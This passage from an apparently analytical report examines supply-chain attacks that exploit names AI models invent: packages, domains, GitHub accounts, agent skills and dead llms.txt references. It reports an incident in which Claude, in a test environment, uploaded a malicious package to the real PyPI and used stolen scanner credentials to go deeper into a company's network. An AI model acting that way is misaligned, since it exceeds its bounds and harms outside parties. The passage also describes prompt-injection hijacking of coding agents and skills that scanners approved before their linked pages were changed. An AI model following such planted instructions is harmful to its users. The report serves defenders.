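- One was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was there to reserve the name.
- One was a package containing no code.

The npm package with malware comes closest to a confirmed slopsquatting attack. A model produced the name while it was unregistered, and somebody then registered it and published malicious code under it. The study doesn't show that this person got the name from a model, or that anyone installed the package. There may have been other such cases. When PyPI removes a malicious package, its creation date disappears, so Churilov had to set such names aside as unknown.

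The 1.1% also does not measure how many names people register because models invent them. Many invented names are sensible names for software, so a developer who has never seen the model's answer might choose one for a new project. The study did not compare the invented names with equally plausible names that models had not produced, which would be needed to tell these cases apart.

### What happened when a list leaked

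Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them only because he accidentally published his list of names that all five models had invented. He sent the list privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket on 29 April 2026. The next day he put it in a public code repository and an open research archive, where it stayed until 7 November.

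If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. Churilov compared the 104 names on the corrected list with 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. He fixed the method in writing before checking any registry. For the main test, he matched the two groups by how often the models gave each name and by the name's length, which left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

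None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones. The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to +2.5. Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but the result is compatible with an increase of 2.5 points, which would more than triple a starting rate of 1%. Churilov calculates that the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%.

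In a simpler comparison of all the names, someone had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to +4.2 percentage points, which allows for an even larger effect.

The leak was also a weak test because few people may have seen the list. Churilov knows of 20 downloads from the archive and one public copy of the repository.

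An attacker could not have registered every name on the list. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the original list's Python names open to registration, a little over a third. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 JavaScript names could be registered. Lanyado had found similar obstacles in other languages. Many invented names for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, began with prefixes reserved for companies such as Microsoft and Google, and many invented Go addresses were under accounts or domains that somebody already held.

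For the 24 unpublished names, the median time from the leak to registration was 89 days, with a range of 13 to 153. A name that only produces an error message when a company first tests its AI tools may therefore lead to a stranger's package a few months later.

### Names that once hosted malware

The models in Churilov's study also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had since removed it. He reports these names separately from the 2,282 invented ones because they had belonged to real packages.

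Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, but most are probably hard to reuse because npm had replaced the 13 malicious packages with its own placeholders and PyPI routinely blocks such names. The finding raises more concern about earlier users. If they received the same suggestions while the malware was still available, the install command would have installed it. There is no evidence on whether this happened or whether the attackers chose the names with models in mind.

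### A rough estimate for defenders

A company can use these figures to estimate how often its AI tools point to a stranger's package. Suppose the tools mention 10,000 packages:

1. At an error rate of 4%, which is within the range for the five 2026 models, 400 of the mentions are invented.
2. If strangers have registered 1.1% of invented names, about four of those 400 mentions lead to a stranger's package.

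The second step assumes that registered names come up as often as other invented names, but a few names account for much of the total. The 104 names that all five models invented make up 42% of invented mentions. At that share, they would account for about 170 of the company's 400 invented mentions, or 1.6 per name. The other 2,178 names would average about 0.1 mentions each.

The result therefore depends heavily on which names strangers have registered. Ten of the 104 shared names would alone account for about 16 mentions, but if strangers had registered none of them, the total would fall to between two and three. A real company's results would probably be even more uneven, since its programmers often work on similar problems and may get the same wrong name repeatedly.

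A mention of a stranger's package can do harm only if the package is malicious and somebody installs it. One of the 25 registered names in the study had known malware. If that share is typical, about one mention in 57,000 would point to malware. If all 22 uninspected packages were also malicious, about four in 10,000 would.

The estimate also misses names that attackers registered before the test, because the measured error rate counts their packages as real.

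## Invented web addresses, repositories and agent skills

Language models also invent other kinds of identifier that they have to supply from memory. For *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) built more than 400,000 prompts from programmers' questions and analyzed the answers of four models from the GPT and Llama families. Besides packages, the models invented web domains, GitHub accounts and plugins for continuous integration, which are ready-made steps that a code host runs when it builds or tests a program. Most of the plugins they recommended did not exist. The models invented more when a prompt explicitly asked them to recommend outside components.

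An invented identifier is a security risk only if a stranger can claim it. For most invented web addresses, nobody can.

### Invented pages and invented domains

A model can get three parts of a web address wrong. In docs.example.com/start, the domain is example.com, "docs" is a subdomain, and "/start" is the path to a page. Whoever holds the domain controls the other two parts. If a model invents a page or subdomain under a real organization's domain, the link fails, but a stranger can't claim it by registering a name. If the model invents the domain itself, anyone can register it. A phantom domain is an unregistered domain that models present as belonging to a real organization.

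Models invent some of the links they cite even when they can search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to research questions. It counted a link as invented if the link failed and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of links were invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed.

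The highest rate came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode, which writes long reports that average 113 links each. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, so long reports do not have to contain many invented links.

These rates combine invented pages with invented domains. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) separates the two for 946 invented sources. The domain responded for 68.5% of them, so the model had probably made up a page on a real site. The other 31.5% failed to connect, which is an upper limit on the share of unregistered domains in this sample, because a registered domain can also lack a working server.

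Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link and looks up failed links in the archive. The share of dead links in the models' answers fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to less than 1%. A much smaller model did worse because it kept suggesting links that the tool had already flagged. The tool protects against a phantom domain only while it is unregistered. Once someone registers the domain and puts up a page, the tool classifies the link as live.

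### Login pages for well-known brands

The security company Netcraft ran an early test of how often models give the wrong domain for a real organization. As Rashid (2025) reports in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, it asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using the kind of wording an ordinary customer might use. The answers contained 97 different domains:

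- 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand.
- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or without content.
- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

The test does not support Rashid's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand does not own, because it counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. Correct domains probably came up more often than wrong ones, so a user's risk was probably lower. It is also unclear how many of the 28 domains a stranger could have registered, since a parked domain already has an owner.

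### Unit 42's search for phantom domains

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, describes a much larger test. Unit 42 is the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its test had three steps:

1. An AI agent researched the products and web portals of 913 brands and wrote 685,339 prompts about them.
2. Two small models answered the prompts at three temperature settings, from highly predictable to highly random. Unit 42 does not name the models, but their developers released one in April 2025 and the other in June 2025.
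3. Software collected the 2.1 million distinct web addresses in the answers and checked whether each one worked and whether it was known to be dangerous.

About 37% of the addresses, or 809,455, led to what Unit 42 calls non-existent domains. Its threat databases flagged another 13,229 (0.61%) as malicious. A further 1.9% were high-risk for other reasons, such as a parked domain.

Unit 42 measured the 37% rate with prompts designed to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise, so it does not describe ordinary use. If a prompt asks for the address of a portal that a brand does not have, any address the model gives will be wrong. The models were also small and more than a year behind the leading systems of December 2026. The rate was still 35% at the most predictable setting, so randomness was not the main cause.

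The malicious addresses already existed, so a model could have reproduced them from its training data, although Unit 42 describes them as hallucinated. Some may be stale references to domains that criminals later took over. The study does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Unit 42 breaks down the 809,455 addresses by the part that the model invented:

| Invented part | Share | Can a stranger register it? |
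|---|---|---|
| Page on a registered domain | 49.7% | No |
| Subdomain of a registered domain | 39.5% | No |
| Whole domain | 10.8% | Yes |

The first row is puzzling because a DNS lookup does not involve the path, so an invented page on a working site should not count as a non-existent domain. Without that row, the share of non-existent addresses falls from 37% to about 19%.

The last row is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's best-known figure, about 250,000 phantom domains open to registration. The row represents only about 87,630 addresses, which can contain at most that many domains, and the true number would be lower because the models often gave several addresses on the same domain.

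Unit 42 may have put some subdomains of unregistered domains in the second row. Its most prominent case involved such addresses. If so, the 250,000 could be right and the breakdown wrong. If the breakdown is right, about 4% of all the addresses were on a domain that a stranger could register.

The April model gave non-existent addresses more often than the June model, at 44.6% against 27.5%, but the June model gave addresses on unregistered domains more often. The domain itself was unregistered in 20% of the June model's non-existent addresses, so about 5.5% of all the addresses it produced were on unregistered domains, compared with about 3% for the April model.

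### Where the attackers got their names

Unit 42 argues that criminals are already exploiting phantom domains. In its main case, the models produced 13 addresses on 8 March 2026 at an unregistered domain that resembled the online marketplace of a national postal service. Both models gave the domain, which appeared even at the most predictable setting. On 31 March, somebody registered it and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected customers' payment details and identity documents.

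Files on the attacker's server showed that the attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker found the domain the same way Unit 42's own test did, through a language model's predictions, but the evidence it presents does not show this. Unit 42 says the assistant's logs covered copying the real shop's pages and programming the server, and it reports nothing from them about how the attacker chose the domain.

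A person could easily have thought of the name. Criminals were registering domains that resemble brand names long before language models existed. Models learn how organizations name their websites from text that people wrote, so a model and a criminal can independently come up with the same plausible name.

Another of Unit 42's cases supports this explanation. On 1 April 2025, an attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates and used it to steal login details. Unit 42's models produced the same domain 11 months later. Unit 42 reasonably presents this as proof that models invent predictable names, but the June model came out after the registration, so the attacker must have found the domain some other way.

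In four other cases, attackers registered a domain 35 to 51 days after the models had produced it. One of these sites offered a malicious Android app in the name of a postal service. These intervals are difficult to interpret because Unit 42 does not report how many of the watched domains were registered in total, or how often people register equally plausible names that no model has produced. Churilov's count of registered package names also lacks a comparison with plausible names that no model has produced.

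Unit 42 also identifies no victim who reached one of these sites through a model's answer, but an automated incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the findings as an incident with realized harm. The OECD's entry, *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, counts the harm as realized because criminals have built and used phishing kits. An AI system wrote this assessment from press coverage, so it is not independent confirmation.

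Attackers can also get their sites into AI answers without relying on invented names. In June 2026, Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reported a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which searched the web before answering. Of 2,905 answers to questions about banks and shops, 1.7% contained a malicious link. These links led to sites that attackers were already running, not to invented domains. Netcraft expects attackers to focus on manipulating search results rather than registering names that models might invent.

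### Watching for predicted domains

Unit 42 uses its results as an early warning system. It keeps a watchlist of the unregistered domains that the models produced and of registered ones that looked suspicious, and compares the list with a continuous feed of new registrations. When somebody registers a listed domain, the system examines the owner and the content. It then blocks the domain, or removes it from the list if the registration looks harmless.

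This addresses a weakness in web filters, which rely heavily on past reports of abuse and so may let a newly registered domain through until someone reports it. Unit 42 detected the fake marketplace on the day it was registered and the site with the Android app within hours.

The watchlist can be useful even if attackers never consult a model, as long as it contains names they are likely to choose. Models may be good at producing such names for the same reason that people are. To judge the list, a buyer would need to know what share of newly registered impersonation sites were already on it and how often its alerts were false alarms. Unit 42 publishes neither number. A fair test would also compare the list with an equally long one compiled without a language model.

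The system has limits even if those numbers are good. An attacker can show harmless content to automated visitors and the real page to people, a tactic that Unit 42 describes. The list includes only names that the models gave in response to the system's prompts, and it cannot warn in advance about a domain that an attacker registered before the test. Blocking protects only customers whose traffic passes through the filter. Palo Alto Networks sells such filters and advertises them in the same article, so it has a reason to emphasize the threat.

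Brands could instead register phantom domains themselves. Rashid calls this impractical because the possible variations are endless. Netcraft also has a commercial interest, since it sells monitoring and removal of fake sites.

A large company could afford to register these domains. Spread over 913 brands, 250,000 domains come to about 270 each, or roughly $4,000 a year per brand at $15 per domain. The larger obstacle is that new prompts and new models would keep producing other names. It is more realistic to register only the few domains that several models give repeatedly, which are also the most likely to reach users.

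### Repositories newer than the model

People often remember the name of a GitHub repository but not the account it belongs to. When they ask an agent to clone the repository (copy it to their computer), the agent has to supply the account name.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, measured how often models name the wrong account as a repository's owner. The researchers gave six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the names of 15 repositories and asked each model 100 times for the command to clone each one. The models had no search tool. They named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for ten popular repositories created in 2025, and in 0.9% of answers for five created between 2013 and 2018.

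The researchers attribute the difference to the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Models correctly identified only repositories that were older than the models' official cutoffs. For most of the recent repositories, a model never gave the right owner in 100 tries.

A model cannot fill this gap by reasoning, because an account name often has no connection with the project's name. A newer model will know about more projects, but not those that appear after its cutoff. People are especially likely to ask for a new project while it is attracting attention.

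The comparison probably overstates the effect of age, because the five old repositories are also among the most popular on GitHub. Each had more than 180,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. The test did not include little-known old repositories, and models might get many of those wrong as well.

A stranger can claim only some of the wrong owner names. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories (1,602 of 6,000), the named account did not exist and anyone could have created it. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across repositories. Many of the other answers named an existing account unrelated to the project. If that account has a repository with the same name, the user gets the wrong code without any error message. Some answers contained only a placeholder, which leads nowhere.

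An attacker could predict some of these wrong addresses but not all of them. In 26 of the 60 combinations of model and recent repository, the model gave the same answer more than half the time. In others, it gave dozens of different owners. Several models also made some of the same errors.

The problem also affected Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. When asked to clone each of the ten recent repositories 50 times, it named the right one in only 10.6% of runs. In 26% it named an account that anyone could have created, almost the same share as for models without tools. Most of the remaining runs produced no usable address. Agents that searched the web first did far better.

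### Skills with two names

Skills present a similar problem for a different reason. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and can run commands there. It can install skills from ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 of them. Each skill has a title for people and a separate identifier for software, and the two can differ considerably. When a user asks for a skill by its title, the assistant has to work out the identifier.

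The researchers asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts (91%), the assistant chose an identifier that nobody had registered. This rate does not apply to the whole marketplace, because the researchers had picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause errors.

One of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 212,000 installations. In 40 tests of this skill, ten with each of four models, the assistant never chose the right identifier, and in 38 it chose the same unregistered one.

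A later training cutoff would not necessarily fix these errors. The researchers attribute one common mistake to ClawHub's own installation guide, which assistants read each time they install a skill. Searching the marketplace does not always help either, because an assistant may automatically install the top result even if it is the wrong skill.

### Tests on working products

The researchers then tested whether claiming a wrong name would let them control an agent. They used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent fetched their version of the resource and then followed the hidden instructions, for example by running a program or sending the researchers the user's conversation.

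| | Coding tools | Personal assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, Copilot Chat, Cline | OpenClaw, ZeroClaw, NanoClaw |
| Trials per configuration | 20 | 10 |
| Fetched the researchers' version | 35% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| Attack succeeded overall | 20% to 65% | 40% to 100% |

Some coding tools followed the instructions immediately after cloning the repository, and others only after the user asked a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project. None of the coding tools refused because of what the files contained. Among the assistants, OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 Codex had the lowest result. It inspected the skill's scripts before using them and sometimes refused to run them.

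These samples are too small to rank the products. The lowest result among the coding tools, four successes in 20 trials, is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

The results also do not show how often a typical request would lead to an attack, because the researchers asked all the coding tools for the same repository, one that most of the models tended to assign to the same wrong owner. They published only harmless copies on ClawHub and GitHub, so they did not test whether the sites would have detected and removed malicious versions.

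The researchers warn that attackers could use this method to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. News outlets reported the warning, for example in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026). The researchers did not build a botnet, and nobody appears to have reported a real attack that used an invented repository or skill name.

Criminals already spread malicious skills by simpler means. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) describes a campaign that AIR Security documented in November 2026. The attackers published working copies of popular skills in 487 GitHub repositories, presented them as improved editions and hid password-stealing software inside. Three security scanners failed to flag them. The names imitated real skills, so the campaign did not depend on a model inventing a name. But it shows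 that malicious skills can stay on GitHub for months, which makes the lack of testing against the platforms' defenses more worrying.

### How the companies responded

The researchers reported their findings to the companies before publishing. Most replied that the problem was outside the scope of their security programs:

- GitHub considered it a risk of AI tools that trust unknown repositories, since creating an account under an available name is normal use of its site.
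- Anthropic pointed to its exclusion of hallucinations and noted that other companies make the agents in the tests. OpenAI also excludes the content of model responses unless it has a further, verifiable effect on the security of its services.
- Cursor excludes attacks in which someone gets the AI to follow untrusted instructions.
- OpenClaw's policy treats a skill as trusted once the user has installed it.
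- NanoClaw replied that its agents run in isolation, so an attack could not reach the rest of the computer. It accepts that an attacker could still take any data the agent can access.

Each company's reply is consistent with that company's rules, but together the replies leave nobody responsible for the wrong name. OpenClaw's position is especially hard to apply here because the user asked for one skill and the assistant installed another.

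A few companies were more receptive. Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards. ClawHub agreed that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk, but said its automated reviews are meant to stop malicious skills. It is considering reserving the identifiers that assistants are most likely to get wrong and checking new skills whose identifiers closely resemble existing ones.

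Reserving identifiers would remove the third condition for harm, because newcomers could no longer take the names. ClawHub can do this fairly easily because it controls the whole marketplace and can see which skills are popular.

The same approach is harder on GitHub. The researchers suggest that code hosts could forbid anyone from reusing an existing repository's name under a different account. But many unrelated projects share a name, and programmers routinely keep the original name when they copy a project to work on it. The researchers also suggest that platforms register likely wrong names in advance and redirect them to the real project, which would affect far fewer users than a ban. The platform would have to update those redirects continually, because models most often get the newest projects wrong.

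## Dead links and abandoned accounts that agents still trust

An agent can reach a stranger's content even when it repeats a reference correctly. A company's documentation, a skill or a program's settings may contain a name that its original owner no longer controls, or that the writer got wrong. A more accurate model does not solve this problem, because it would copy the same name.

### Installation instructions for agents

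Many companies now publish documentation for agents. The usual format is llms.txt, a text file in which a website describes itself and lists its most important pages. Jeremy Howard, an early developer of language models, proposed the format in September 2024. Some sites add a longer version called llms-full.txt. Software companies often include installation commands in these files so an agent can set up a product without reading the whole manual.

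The llms.txt format is not an official standard, but Google has encouraged its use. In May 2026 it added a check for the file to Lighthouse, Chrome's tool for auditing websites, as 三村 reports in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (2026). On 1 November 2026 the directory APIs.io requested the file from each company it lists that offers programming interfaces. Of the 26,886 sites that answered, 7,588 (28%) had one, according to *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026).

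In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at the Israeli startup Pandex reported searching llms.txt and llms-full.txt files for names that a stranger could claim. They scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defense contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies, and found 8,265 of these files. On 120 of the domains, or about 2%, a file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered (Schneier, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*).

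Other accounts give different totals. 三村 reports 8,565 files and more than 237 claimable names, from an initial pool of about 15,000 companies. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* also gives 8,565 and 237. This file count differs from the earlier one by one digit, so one of them is probably a typing error. The other two figures are compatible, since 120 is the number of affected websites and 237 is the number of names, or about two per site.

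The names belonged to six package registries, including PyPI and npm, and to expired domains. Some were subdomains that hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify give to their customers. Once a customer abandons one, another can take it.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several ways a dead name can get into official documentation. Someone may have mistyped it or copied it from the wrong place, or the company may have renamed or abandoned the package. A language model may also have invented the name while writing the documentation. The next agent then has good reason to trust the name because it appears in the company's official instructions.

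### What the test packages recorded

To find out whether anyone followed these references, Hertz and colleagues registered a handful of the unclaimed names. They published harmless packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. 三村 reports that the first contact came within four minutes, from what the researchers identified as a Fortune 500 company, and that another such company followed within the hour. A few dozen more contacts came over time, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups.

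Security scanners also install new packages, so a call-back within minutes does not by itself show that an agent followed the documentation. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an incident in which one of these scanners became a victim. Claude, working in a test environment, found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI.

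The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems outside the test downloaded it, including a security company's scanner. Claude's code copied credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's network. The document was inside the test environment, so the outside systems probably found the package by watching the registry for new uploads. The incident also shows that an agent can be the one that registers an unclaimed name.

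The test packages from Hertz's team recorded the chain of programs that had launched them, which was better evidence than the timing of the call-backs. If an agent opened a command window that started an installer, and the installer ran the package, the record showed the agent at the top of the chain. These records implicated Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes, which ordinary download counts could not have done.

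The records don't show where the agent found the name. It could have come from the llms.txt file, an ordinary web page with the same instructions, or a command from the user. Hertz and colleagues partly addressed this gap with laboratory tests on five configurations of leading models and two command-line agents. In some runs, an agent given only a task and a vendor's name looked up the vendor's documentation and installed an unregistered package.

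The study therefore shows that agents follow dead references inside large companies. It does not show how likely a particular agent is to do so, because the researchers could not count the agents that read the same instructions and installed nothing. The few dozen call-backs came from a handful of names, and the other names may have produced none.

### A command that somebody had already claimed

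The researchers found that someone had already registered one name, apparently for malicious purposes. Clerk, which provides login systems for websites, had published a real command for agents to run, but the command belonged to a package with a different name. A stranger had registered the command's name on npm and published a package under that name that sent information about the user's computer to an outside server.

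The tool npx runs a command from an installed package if it can find one, and otherwise downloads the npm package with the same name as the command. A programmer who had installed Clerk's package would therefore get the right program, but an agent that ran the same command on a new computer could get the stranger's.

After the researchers reported the problem, Clerk changed its documentation to specify the real package, which belongs to a scope that only Clerk controls. The change protects agents that read the new version but does not correct copies of the old instructions in other projects or in a model's training data.

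Like huggingface-cli, which Lanyado tested, the Clerk package name is the name of a command mistaken for the package that provides it, but here the mistake came from the vendor's own instructions. The Clerk package is stronger evidence of a real threat than an empty test package, though the stranger's purpose is uncertain, as it was with PhantomRaven.

### Instructions that were harmless when written

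Unlike prompt injection, dead references don't require anyone to plant a malicious instruction, as Hertz explains in remarks that a reader quotes below Schneier's post. The instruction can come from a company's own documentation and be harmless when written. It becomes dangerous if someone else later claims the package or domain it mentions.

This makes the problem hard to detect by reading the text. A prompt injection filter might flag a command to ignore earlier instructions or send away a password, but an instruction to install a vendor's package is normal. Only the registry's record shows that the package has no owner or has a new one.

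Monitoring an llms.txt file for changes does not help much either. It could reveal an intruder's edit, but a reference can become dangerous while the file stays the same. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found 110 hosting and infrastructure companies that published an llms.txt file, and none had a control that would detect a change to it.

The company that publishes the documentation is in the best position to fix it. It can look up every package and domain the documentation mentions, correct references to any that don't exist, and repeat the check as names expire. It could also register a missing package name, which would protect people who use old copies of the instructions. TechRadar recommends cleaning up the documentation as the more immediate remedy.

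The other proposed remedy is for agents to stop treating documentation as instructions to execute. Applied strictly, this would prevent agents from doing much of what people want, since setting up software usually means following the vendor's instructions. Sandboxes and human approval can limit the damage while still letting agents use the documentation.

An attacker who registers an expired domain can also put hidden instructions (prompt injection) on its pages. An agent that followed a link from a trusted site may be more likely to obey them.

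### What most llms.txt files contain

Hertz sampled mostly large companies, while Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers a much broader range of websites. In its July crawl, Common Crawl requested the two files from a large random sample of sites it could already reach and from some sites known to publish them. It analyzed the 584,107 text files that came back with content.

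| Feature of the file | Number | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Produced from a template | about 399,000 | 68.27% |
| Contains no links | about 132,000 | 22.56% |
| Advertises its own domain for sale | about 14,800 | 2.54% |
| Shows signs of text copied from a chatbot | about 8,400 | 1.43% |
| Mildly steers the model, for example toward certain pages | 3,793 | 0.65% |
| Tells the model to promote a product | 102 | 0.02% |
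| Contains a genuine prompt injection | 4 | 0.0007% |

The 2.54% is the share of files on domains that are for sale, not the share with dead references. Nearly all of these files seem to come from the domain company GoDaddy, which puts a short sales message for language models on domains it has parked. These messages typically contain no links, so they don't send agents to unowned names. But they show that a domain without a real website can still return a file when an agent requests documentation. A buyer could replace the sales message with installation instructions, which agents would then reach through older references to the domain.

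Prompt injections were very rare in Common Crawl's search, and the four genuine ones seemed to be demonstrations or jokes; one was an instruction to become a catgirl. In Hertz's sample, about one domain in 50 had a dead reference. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, and Common Crawl searched for fixed phrases, so it could have missed some injections. Still, the results suggest that ordinary mistakes are more common in these files than deliberate attacks.

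Many of the files are carelessly made. The signs of chatbot text include unfilled placeholders such as "[Insert company name]", and a company that publishes a file without noticing its own name is missing may not have checked the package names either. The 1.43% is a minimum, since a model can write a file without leaving such signs.

Common Crawl also found files that described their own sites incorrectly. It checked 32 files that listed its crawler as blocked against the sites' robots.txt files, which contain the actual rules for crawlers. One site did not allow the check. None of the other 31 blocked the crawler, although some kept it away from particular pages. Package names can become outdated in the same way when a company changes its software but not the description written for agents.

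The website builder Wix alone produced 41% of the files. A wrong address in one of its templates would appear on many sites, but Wix could fix all of them by changing the template.

Most llms.txt files may have no readers. According to Common Crawl's summary of a study by the search marketing company Ahrefs, 28% of the 137,210 domains studied published an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files had received no requests. That would leave about 1,200 files that had received any requests. Another company, Semrush, watched one site for two months and saw no visits from four well-known AI crawlers.

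These findings are consistent with Hertz's call-backs, because the crawlers in Semrush's test collect pages for AI companies, while a coding agent fetches documentation when its user needs it. The danger is probably concentrated in the small share of llms.txt files that describe software people ask agents to install, since a dead name in a restaurant's file is unlikely to matter.

Common Crawl has published the files it collected, so other researchers could repeat Hertz's search on a sample about 70 times as large and learn how common dead references are outside large companies. The researchers would need to report the affected names privately, since strangers could register the names on a public list.

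### Skills that change after review

Skills can contain the same kind of reference. A marketplace may scan a skill before listing it, but the scan covers only the skill's own files, and many skills tell the agent to fetch a page from somewhere else. Whoever controls that page can change it after the scan without changing the skill.

The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026, as The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes:

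1. AIR wrote a skill for building web pages with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill told the agent to follow setup instructions at an outside address that AIR controlled.
2. The address at first led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried, including tools from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe.
3. AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. It then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, designers and salespeople.
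4. Once people had installed the skill, AIR changed the outside page. The new version told agents to download and run a script, which collected only the user's email address.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. Nobody has confirmed either claim, and AIR had a commercial reason to publicize them because it was launching its own managed marketplace for skills.

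The method is better established. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had evaded ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and three scanners built into major skill registries. The Next Web reports that criminals had used outside pages this way for months. The PhantomRaven packages exploited a similar gap, since the code that collected data was at an outside address, not on npm.

AIR controlled the outside address from the beginning, so it did not need to claim anyone's abandoned name. But a skill written in good faith can also become dangerous. Its author might link to a setup guide on someone else's website. If the website's owner lets the domain expire, a stranger can buy it and change the guide, even though the skill once passed a fair review.

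A content hash of the skill does not prevent this, because it covers the link but not the page it points to. Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside pages for this reason. The skills with instructions to run react-codeshift had a related weakness, since they depended on a package outside the skill.

Reviewers can follow a skill's outside links and check them again later. Rechecking would have revealed the change in AIR's demonstration, but some agents might have seen the new page first, and an attacker can hide such a change from automated checks. Storing a copy of the guide inside the skill is safer because reviewers and agents then read the same text, but the author has to update the copy when the software changes.

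Using several scanners is no substitute. Research cited by The Next Web found that seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills or problems that any of them flagged. They disagreed partly because each examined a skill without checking its outside links or later changes.

### Reused account names on GitHub

Agents also follow links to GitHub repositories. After an owner renames or deletes an account, strangers can sometimes claim its repositories' old addresses. In 2023 the security company Aqua sampled 1.25 million repository names from records of GitHub activity in 2019 and found that strangers could take over about 37,000 of them, or 2.95%. The sample included little-used projects, so the rate may be different for the links agents follow. The count of 304 renamed accounts behind tools for agents, mentioned earlier, is smaller but more relevant.

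GitHub retires a repository's address if the repository is used heavily enough. One threshold in its documentation is more than 100 clones in the week before the owner renames the account.

This protects projects that are popular when their owner leaves. An old project may have little traffic that week but still appear in tutorials, documentation and skills, where an agent can follow the reference years later. Lowering the threshold would protect more users but also make more old addresses permanently unavailable to people with no connection to the earlier project.

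A user can avoid the problem by pinning a repository to an exact commit, which is one recorded version of its files. Git, the system GitHub uses to store code, derives a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so a stranger who takes the account name cannot put different files under the same identifier. But ordinary links in documentation rarely include a commit identifier.

### Reused names on Hugging Face

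Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing AI models. Each model's address combines an account name and a model name, much like a GitHub address. In September 2025, Unit 42 described how strangers could claim old addresses on the site, a problem it called model namespace reuse.

If the original owner deleted the account, programs that request the model get an error until a stranger registers the old account name and publishes a model under the same name. If the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the original account, the old address redirects to the new address, so users have little reason to update their programs. As on GitHub, the redirect stops if a stranger claims the old account name and publishes a model at the same address.

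Model files can be as dangerous as software because some formats let a file run code when a program loads it. Even without such code, a stranger could supply a backdoored model.

Unit 42 found thousands of public code repositories that referred to model names a stranger could claim. It also tested the model catalogs of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run models from Hugging Face. Some of the models there came from deleted accounts. Unit 42 registered the names of such accounts, uploaded its own models and could then run code in the environments where the two services deployed them. A customer who trusted the catalog would have had little reason to suspect that the model had a new owner.

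Google responded by scanning its catalog daily for models whose original accounts no longer exist and blocking their deployment. This covers customers who use the catalog, but not programs that download directly from Hugging Face. A daily scan could also miss an account that a stranger claims between scans, unless Google compares the new owner with the old one.

Unit 42 recommended pinning each model to a specific commit or keeping a copy in storage the user controls. Either would stop a new owner from changing what an existing program loads. A program that pins a model without saving a copy would still stop working if the owner deleted the model.

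### Publishing rights tied to an old name

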